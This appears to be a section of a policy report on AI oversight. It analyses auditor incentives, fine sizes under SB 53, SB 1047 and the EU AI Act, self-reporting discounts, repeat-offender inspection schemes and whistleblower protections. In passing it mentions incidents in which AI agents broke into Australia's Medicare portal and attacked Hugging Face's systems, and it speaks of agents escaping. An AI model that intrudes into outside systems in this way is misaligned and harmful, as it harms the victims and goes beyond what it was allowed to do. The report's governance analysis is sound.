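*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to show how regulation can fail when a government pays auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch.

In one model, each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools. An auditor with good tools catches unsafe behaviour 60% of the time but makes a loss of 1 without government support. An auditor without them catches nothing and breaks even. Developers can tell the two kinds of auditor apart, but the government can't. Where good auditing is a strong enough deterrent, developers learn to behave safely only when they face an auditor with good tools.

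A bounty of 1.2 then has almost no effect. The good auditor deters unsafe behaviour, so it has nobody to catch and still loses 1. The poor auditor breaks even while developers take risks. Auditors therefore stop investing, and a larger bounty doesn't help.

Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor 1.2 and taking the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour, which they call a "vigilant incentive". A good auditor keeps the payment and ends up 0.2 ahead, while a poor one loses it and breaks even. In their simulations, many auditors then invested in good tools, though some later became complacent.

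This works only if the government discovers what auditors have missed. In the model it always does. If it discovered only 30% of failures, a poor auditor would usually keep its payment, and the payment would have to exceed 3.3 instead of 1 to make investing worthwhile. In the running example, even a dangerous AI model has only a 5% chance of causing a disaster, so a regulator that waited for disasters would hardly ever reclaim a payment. It would need backchecks to find failures sooner.

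Bova et al. also compare private auditors with a government regulator that is equally good at detecting unsafe behaviour. The government deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows developers down when the risks are low enough for society to prefer speed. Private auditors tend to stop investing in those cases because they can't earn the payment. The private auditors' advantage matters less when outsiders would suffer much of the harm, as they would in an AI catastrophe. The incentives also work less well with 10 developers than with the 50 in the standard version of the model.

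### What the regulator has to decide

The designs differ most in who controls the assessor and the findings.

| Design | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Developer | Developer | Developer in full; state and public with redactions | No dedicated oversight body |
| California verifiers and auditors | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Client; the state sees the verifier's methods | Government Operations Agency |
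| Evaluators inside the company | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Nobody, unless the agreement provides for it |
| Government testing | Government | Usually taxpayers | Government | Legislature, courts or official auditors |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer picks the insurer, which picks any tester | Developer, through the premium | Insurer | Insurance regulator; the insurer also bears losses |

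The regulator should select the assessor if it has the power to. It could pick a firm at random from a list of qualified ones and let the developer reject any firm that also works for a close rival. A regulator without this power can ask the developer how it chose the assessor, which others it approached, and whether it has ever replaced an assessor after an unfavorable report.

Developers can bear the cost without paying the assessor directly. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes, and legislators could extend those charges to finance a common fund for assessments. The fund should cover computing as well as salaries, so that assessors don't need free credits from the company they are investigating.

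The assessor should send its full findings to the regulator and the developer at the same time. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the developer a formal opportunity to correct factual errors, with safeguards to prevent it from influencing the conclusions. If the developer objects to sending sensitive material to a state office, an official could read the unredacted report on the developer's premises.

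Assessors also need to be checked. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which could withdraw an assessor's accreditation. Creating one would take legislation, but a regulator can start backchecks sooner. Once a model is public, the regulator can ask a second laboratory to repeat a random fifth of the first assessor's tests that need only a customer's access.

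## Setting penalties and protections so that bad news is reported

Even independent assessors will miss some false reports, so whether a developer hides bad news depends on what it loses if it is caught and what happens to it if it comes forward. If admitting a problem brings the same fine as being caught lying about it, the developer does better to keep quiet, because it may never be caught.

### What it takes to deter a lie worth $50 million

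A developer that cares only about money has no reason to conceal a bad result if

chance of being caught × penalty ≥ gain from concealment

Suppose hiding a failed safeguard is worth $50 million to a developer. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so a developer certain to be caught would still gain $49 million. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, which deters concealment if the chance of being caught exceeds 8.3%.

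California considered larger fines. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 shows that late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The table assumes that this computing cost $1 billion.

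| Rule | Largest fine for one violation | Chance of being caught needed to deter a $50 million concealment |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as passed | $1 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
| SB 53 before the late amendments | $10 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 50% |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | 17% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 8.3% |

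Concealing one problem can break several rules. A developer might make a false statement in its release report, leave out a required summary and depart from its own framework. Together, these violations would allow fines of up to $3 million under SB 53. But the maximum fines would match a gain of $50 million only if the developer committed 50 separate violations, all of them certain to be discovered.

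The fine may also be the smallest part of what a developer loses. California is suing OpenAI under other laws and is seeking court-ordered changes as well as money. In the running example, a court order that delayed a release by three months would cost the developer $125 million. That loss plus a $1 million fine would deter the concealment if the chance of being caught exceeded 40%. If customers also cancelled contracts worth $100 million, a 22% chance would be enough.

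Losing the regulator's trust also deters lying. In the earlier example, a developer caught lying had to pay for outside tests from then on. At a detection rate of 30%, that was enough to deter a lie worth up to $27 million. If the lie were worth $50 million, a fine of $77 million would cover the remaining $23 million.

SB 53 fines only large developers, and it fines the company rather than the people who decide to hide a result. A manager might stand to earn a $500,000 bonus for an on-time release and see a 10% chance that a hidden result would be discovered. The manager's expected loss would match the bonus only if discovery cost them $5 million. Dismissal and forfeited shares might cost that much. Legislators could also fine executives who sign reports they know to be false, but those fines would make executives reluctant to sign anything specific.

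A regulator can save money by checking less often and raising fines, but only up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it has. If only one lie in 1,000 came to light, the fine for this concealment would have to be $50 billion to deter it. Very large fines also frighten honest developers, who may make mistakes, and give them another reason not to run a difficult test.

### Charging less for an admission

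Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much a regulator should reduce the penalty for offenders who report their own violations. An offender who stays silent expects to pay the full penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the penalty for reporting is equal to that or slightly lower, the offender will report. The expected penalty for breaking the rule stays about the same, so the discount doesn't encourage violations.

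If the penalty is $600 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, a developer that hides a violation will pay $60 million on average, so the charge for one that reports itself should be just under $60 million. A developer that would gain $50 million by releasing a model without a promised safeguard then has no reason to do so. One that would gain $70 million will still release the model, but it will report the violation. The table shows what happens at other charges.

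| Charge for a developer that reports itself | Does it report? | Breaches that still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | All of them |
| $30 million | Yes | Those worth more than $30 million |
| $59 million | Yes | Those worth more than $59 million |
| $100 million | No | Those worth more than $60 million |

A complete amnesty for developers that report their own breaches would therefore bring in every report but deter no breaches. Charging them $100 million would deter almost exactly as much as charging them $59 million, but none would report, so the regulator would have to find every breach itself. Kaplow and Shavell emphasise that self-reporting saves on enforcement. They also mention in passing that early notice can limit the damage, as with a toxic spill. In AI, that may be the greater benefit. For example, the flaw in Australia's Medicare portal stayed open for 29 days after OpenAI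 knew its agent had broken in.

In this model, the developer keeps what it gained from the breach whether or not it reports. But an AI developer that admits to a failed safeguard may have to withdraw its AI model. If withdrawal would cost $50 million, and discovery would force the same withdrawal, the expected cost of silence is 10% of $650 million, or $65 million. Reporting costs $50 million plus the charge, so the developer will report only if the charge is below $15 million. A regulator that overlooks the cost of withdrawal and sets the charge at $59 million will get no reports.

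The discount should also shrink as evidence builds. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, police know that somebody committed a crime, and a suspect who confesses should get a large sentence reduction if they have little evidence but only a slight one if they have plenty. Once the chance of being caught has risen to 80%, a developer that faces a $600 million penalty and reports itself should pay about $480 million. By that reasoning, OpenAI would have earned very little leniency for confirming the Hugging Face attack five days after the victim had announced it.

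A developer often knows better than the regulator how likely an incident is to come out. Suppose one breakout left traces on a victim's servers and has a 50% chance of discovery, while another appears only in internal logs and has a 2% chance. With a flat charge of $60 million for reported breakouts, the developer would report the first and hide the second. With a charge just under $12 million, it would report both, but it would pay little for any breach. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, study offenders who learn their own chance of being caught after the offence. They find that the best discount for reporting shrinks as those chances become more varied, at least when the chances are evenly spread.

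SB 53 doesn't promise a lower fine to a developer that reports its own violation. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, and the Attorney General can decide not to sue. Even a guaranteed waiver would achieve little, though, because leniency works only if the penalty for staying silent is large. A developer with a 10% chance of being caught faces only $100,000 in expected fines if it stays silent.

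The discount also can't get developers to report incidents they haven't noticed. Kaplow and Shavell list ignorance among the reasons offenders stay silent, along with discounts that are too small and underestimating the risk of being caught. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the Medicare break-in for about 55 days. A regulator could therefore reserve the discount for developers that regularly search their own logs.

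### Checking past offenders more often

If the legislature won't raise the maximum fine, a regulator can still get more compliance from a small one by checking some developers more often than others. The economist Winston Harrington proposed a scheme for this in 1988, and Cason and Gangadharan explain and test it in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006). The regulator puts firms into two groups and rarely inspects those in the lenient group. Any firm it catches breaking the rules there moves to a strict group, with more inspections and often higher fines, and can return only after an inspection finds it compliant. A firm in the strict group then has reason to comply both to avoid the fine and to return to the lenient group.

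Harrington's model implies a limit on the cost that a firm in the strict group will bear in order to comply:

limit = S + d × r × (S − L) / (1 − d + d × p)

S and L are a violator's expected fines per period in the strict and lenient groups, d is the discount factor, r is the chance that complying for one period moves a firm out of the strict group, and p is the chance of an inspection in the lenient group.

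Suppose a regulator normally checks one report in 10, but once it catches a developer lying, it checks all of that developer's reports until one proves true. With a fine of $1 million for each false report and a discount factor of 0.9, S is $1 million, L is $100,000, r is 1 and p is 0.1. The limit is then $5.3 million, over five times what the fine alone could deter.

This depends on many future dealings, because the reward for honesty is lighter treatment later. If only four dealings remain after the current one, the limit falls to $3.4 million. In the last dealing it is $1 million, because the developer no longer gains anything by leaving the strict group. Even with endless dealings, the scheme can't deter the $50 million concealment.

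The scheme also leaves a lot of lying in the lenient group, where a false report is profitable if it is worth more than the expected fine of $100,000. A developer that gained $3 million from each false report would lie about 10 times before being caught, tell the truth once in the strict group, then return to the lenient group and lie again. At four reports a year, each cycle would take almost three years. The regulator could release developers from the strict group after only a quarter of their truthful reports, which would raise the average stay there to four reports. But the limit would then fall to $2.1 million, and this developer would lie even in the strict group.

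Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme on 114 students at Purdue University. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars, more than the expected fine of 150 in the strict group. But a student found complying in the strict group had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group, so in theory students should always comply in the strict group and never in the lenient one. They actually complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% in the lenient group, which shows that they responded to the incentives, but much less sharply than predicted.

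Economists have also questioned how well the scheme explains what real companies do. Harrington wanted to explain why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are low. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, found that minor violations were common in Norway, where enforcement of minor rules was lax. Serious violations were less common, but companies also had more reason to fear punishment for them. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's results rely heavily on firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs. The results may not hold without those assumptions, and an AI regulator doesn't know what each developer would gain from lying.

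Cason and Gangadharan also describe a harsher version of the scheme, with a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. If inspectors sometimes classify a compliant firm as a violator, every firm eventually ends up in that group. Tests of AI models also produce false alarms, so a regulator needs to give developers a way out of any such group.

When a regulator catches a false report, auditing the developer's earlier reports may deter cheating better than auditing its later ones. In a tax experiment by Alm and colleagues, summarised by Cason and Gangadharan, people cheated less when getting caught led to audits of earlier years than when it led to audits of later years. People who faced only later audits could cheat until caught, then be honest until the extra audits ended. Auditing the past requires old records, which often don't exist for pollution, but SB 53 requires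 developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. A regulator that finds one false report could therefore reopen the previous four. If those were false too, the developer would face $5 million in fines instead of $1 million.

### What companies admit when they inspect themselves

*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) reports a field experiment in Norway that measured how much companies leave out when they report on themselves. Telle worked with Norway's environmental protection agency, which had begun to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics. About 2,000 firms imported such goods from Asia. The agency chose firms at random within groups of similar ones and obtained results from 534 audits between 2007 and 2010. In 114 of these audits an official visited the firm and filled in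 a form, while in the other 420 the firm filled in the form itself and posted it back.

Officials found at least one violation in 54% of the visits but in only 30% of the self-audits. Firms were randomly assigned to one or the other, so violations should have been about equally common in both groups, which means the self-audits missed roughly 44% of the firms in violation. Some of those firms may not have understood the rules, and the agency didn't record how serious each violation was. Still, firms were legally obliged to answer and knew that the agency could report serious violations to the police.

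If developers with dangerous models were as forthcoming as these importers, 56% of them would say so. In the running example, a "safe" report would then lower the regulator's estimate of danger from 20% to 10%. The share of AI developers who admit danger could be lower than 56%, because a frontier developer has much more to gain by hiding it than the importers had by hiding a violation.

The agency also tested two ways of improving compliance. It sent some randomly chosen firms a letter saying that audits would become much more frequent, which they did. The letter had no effect on violations, but actual audits reduced them. Among firms audited the year before, 26% were in violation, compared with 41% of the others. Telle thinks the letter failed because the agency usually gave violators a warning and a deadline before punishing them, so more audits didn't mean more punishment. If a California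 official announces closer scrutiny of safety reports without the power to follow it up, the announcement will probably have little effect.

The United States has tried the kind of leniency that Kaplow and Shavell recommend. Under its Audit Policy of 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency can reduce or waive a company's civil penalty if the company finds a violation through a documented self-audit, discloses it and corrects it within 60 days (Stafford, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*). The waiver applies to the part of the fine that reflects the gravity of the offence. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule, so the discount doesn't make violations profitable.

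Researchers disagree about whether inspections lead companies to report their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that used the disclosure policy in the two years from October 1998 with 551 that the authorities had caught breaking a rule. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. But inspections presumably helped catch many of the companies in the comparison group, which would make it hard to tell whether inspections also encouraged disclosure.

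The 551 companies mostly disclosed reporting violations, such as missing paperwork, rather than illegal emissions. They were also more likely to be large. An AI regulator that offers leniency should therefore expect to hear about late filings before failed safeguards, and shouldn't take a large number of admissions as proof that developers are disclosing the important violations.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that reported themselves and committed to self-policing went on to have fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution, on average, and that regulators inspected them less. Both effects were clear among facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence of either among those with a history of violations. Companies chose whether to take part, so the study can't prove that self-policing caused the improvement. It does suggest that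 regulators can use a facility's record to decide when an admission justifies fewer inspections.

Toffel and Short also explain why regulators can be too lenient. A regulator can learn something from a company's decision to join a voluntary programme only if a badly run company would find joining too burdensome. Agencies that try to attract members by making a programme free and easy remove that burden. Similarly, if admitting a fault has no downside for an AI developer and brings a faster review, opportunists will admit small faults too.

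### Confidential reports from pilots

American aviation has a reporting system that protects the person who reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. They told their own company, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

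The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 but soon concluded that people would report more freely to another agency. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report errors and near misses. NASA removes their names, looks for patterns and issues alerts.

The FAA has agreed not to use these reports to punish the people who send them. A pilot who files within 10 days of an accidental violation can also avoid a fine or a suspended licence for it, even if the FAA finds out some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot found to have broken the rules in the previous five years can't avoid a penalty this way.

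NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will use such a system. Without a comparison group, though, nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented. Pilots also have a personal reason to report hazards that could kill them, whereas an AI developer's staff may be in no particular danger from a failed safeguard.

California's incident reporting differs from this in almost every respect. Companies file the reports, most near misses don't qualify, and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to other state agencies with no promise that the reports won't lead to a penalty. A closer copy would let an engineer at any developer report a near miss to a body with no enforcement powers, which could then warn the other developers without naming the company. The protection would cover the engineer and not the developer, so California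 could still fine the developer if it learned of the same event from another source.

### Employees who know the real results

A developer is more likely to be found out if people who know the truth can safely contradict its report. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traces how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases and the media 13%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator responsible for protecting investors. No single group revealed most of the cases. The study could include only frauds that were discovered, so it doesn't show who would have been best placed to find the rest.

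Of the employees who revealed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Financial rewards encouraged employees to report fraud. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

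California's SB 53 protects some employees who report safety problems but offers them no reward. The protection covers "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a violation or danger.

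The rules for enforcing these protections are fairly strong. According to the National Law Review, covered employees can sue for themselves, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce the rest of the Act. If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can issue an order to protect the employee while the case continues, and must consider whether retaliation would frighten colleagues into silence. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

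Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a disclosure, and every quarter they must share the disclosures with officers and directors, except those a disclosure accuses. This could help a safety researcher get past a manager who ignores bad results. But staff may doubt that a disclosure is anonymous if only four people knew about the test.

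Critics object mainly to how few people the whistleblower protections cover. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. The California State Assembly analysis confirms that the amendments removed contractors from coverage. An outside tester, or an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents, could see the same evidence as a covered employee without the same protection.

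The Act leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, so "illusion" is too strong for the law as a whole. Employees outside the safety team can still report violations of SB 53 under that general law, but it doesn't cover dangers that break no law. A software engineer who believes a model is about to cause a disaster, but can't identify a violation, lacks the protection that a covered employee would have. This could easily happen, because developers set their own thresholds.

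Suppose 20 people at a developer know about a hidden test result, hiding it gains the developer $50 million, and only five of the 20 are protected if they report it. Each protected person has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the others never do, and the regulator's own checks have a 10% chance of finding it. The overall chance of discovery is 23%, so deterring the concealment would take a $220 million penalty. If all 20 were protected, the chance would be 51%, and $98 million would be enough. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but the example shows how broader protection can partly substitute for a larger fine.

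A reward could raise the 3%, but under the present cap even 30% of a fine would be at most $300,000. Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, and some could lose more than that if the disclosure reduced the company's value.

The EU protects a wider group, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. Its Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office has had an online channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. The Directive protects people who report breaches of the law, so those who report a danger that breaks no rule may be unprotected in Europe too.

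U.S. senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide. It would also cover reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, which would fill the gap California law leaves for engineers outside the safety team.

### Victims, rivals and researchers

Victims have their own evidence. Hugging Face could reconstruct what OpenAI's agents did because they did it on Hugging Face's systems. But a victim sees only the part of an incident that affected it, and may want to limit publicity, as Services Australia's head of cybersecurity did.

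SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The Office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public. It would do better to prioritize public reports of events that the developer has not reported.

Rival developers have the expertise to notice that a claimed test result is implausible. They may also gain from a false accusation, so a regulator should treat a rival's complaint as a reason to look for evidence, not as evidence. A rival's silence isn't reassuring either, because if several developers have had similar breakouts, each may prefer not to start an argument about who has had the most.

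Researchers can test released models, but a developer's terms of use may prohibit the attacks that would reveal a weak safeguard, and the developer can close the accounts of researchers who break those terms. SB 53 doesn't include the legal protection for outside evaluators that California's expert advisers recommended. A legislature could protect researchers who test in good faith, avoid harming users and tell the developer about a flaw before publishing it. Meanwhile, a regulator can ask each developer whether it has suspended or threatened any outside researcher in the past year.

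### Whether leniency and secrecy protect offenders

If a developer admits to a dangerous breach and pays a tenth of the normal fine, its victims will feel that it got off lightly. Their complaint is reasonable if the regulator would soon have found the breach anyway. But if the regulator had only a 10% chance of finding it, a developer that stayed silent would usually have paid no fine, and nobody would have been warned.

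The other reports the regulator receives also become more useful. If leniency led 90% of developers with dangerous models to admit the danger, instead of 50%, the chance that a model reported as safe is dangerous would fall from 11% to 2.4%. Developers with safe models would benefit too, because the regulator would have less reason to doubt them.

This argument holds only if the discount doesn't make breaches profitable. The regulator should take back whatever the developer gained from the breach, leave victims free to claim compensation, and refuse the discount to developers that broke the rule deliberately or have broken it before. But a developer that can't get leniency has no reason to confess, so a smaller discount for a repeat offender may be better than none, particularly if people are still in danger.

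Confidentiality is harder to defend than a reduced fine, because it also hides what the regulator does. If California's Office of Emergency Services received a serious report and ignored it, outsiders might never know, because they will see only anonymised annual totals. Whistleblowers' reports are also exempt from the public records law, and from 2027 the Attorney General must publish similar totals for them. Even these totals may be vague, because there are so few developers.

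Regulators have good reason to keep some details secret, such as which employee reported an incident, or how an agent escaped if others could copy the method. That doesn't justify hiding the incident itself indefinitely. A regulator could promise to withhold the developer's name for 90 days, long enough to fix the fault, and then publish a short account of what happened and how the regulator responded. People whose data or systems the model reached need to know much sooner, so this promise should never delay the developer's duty to tell them.
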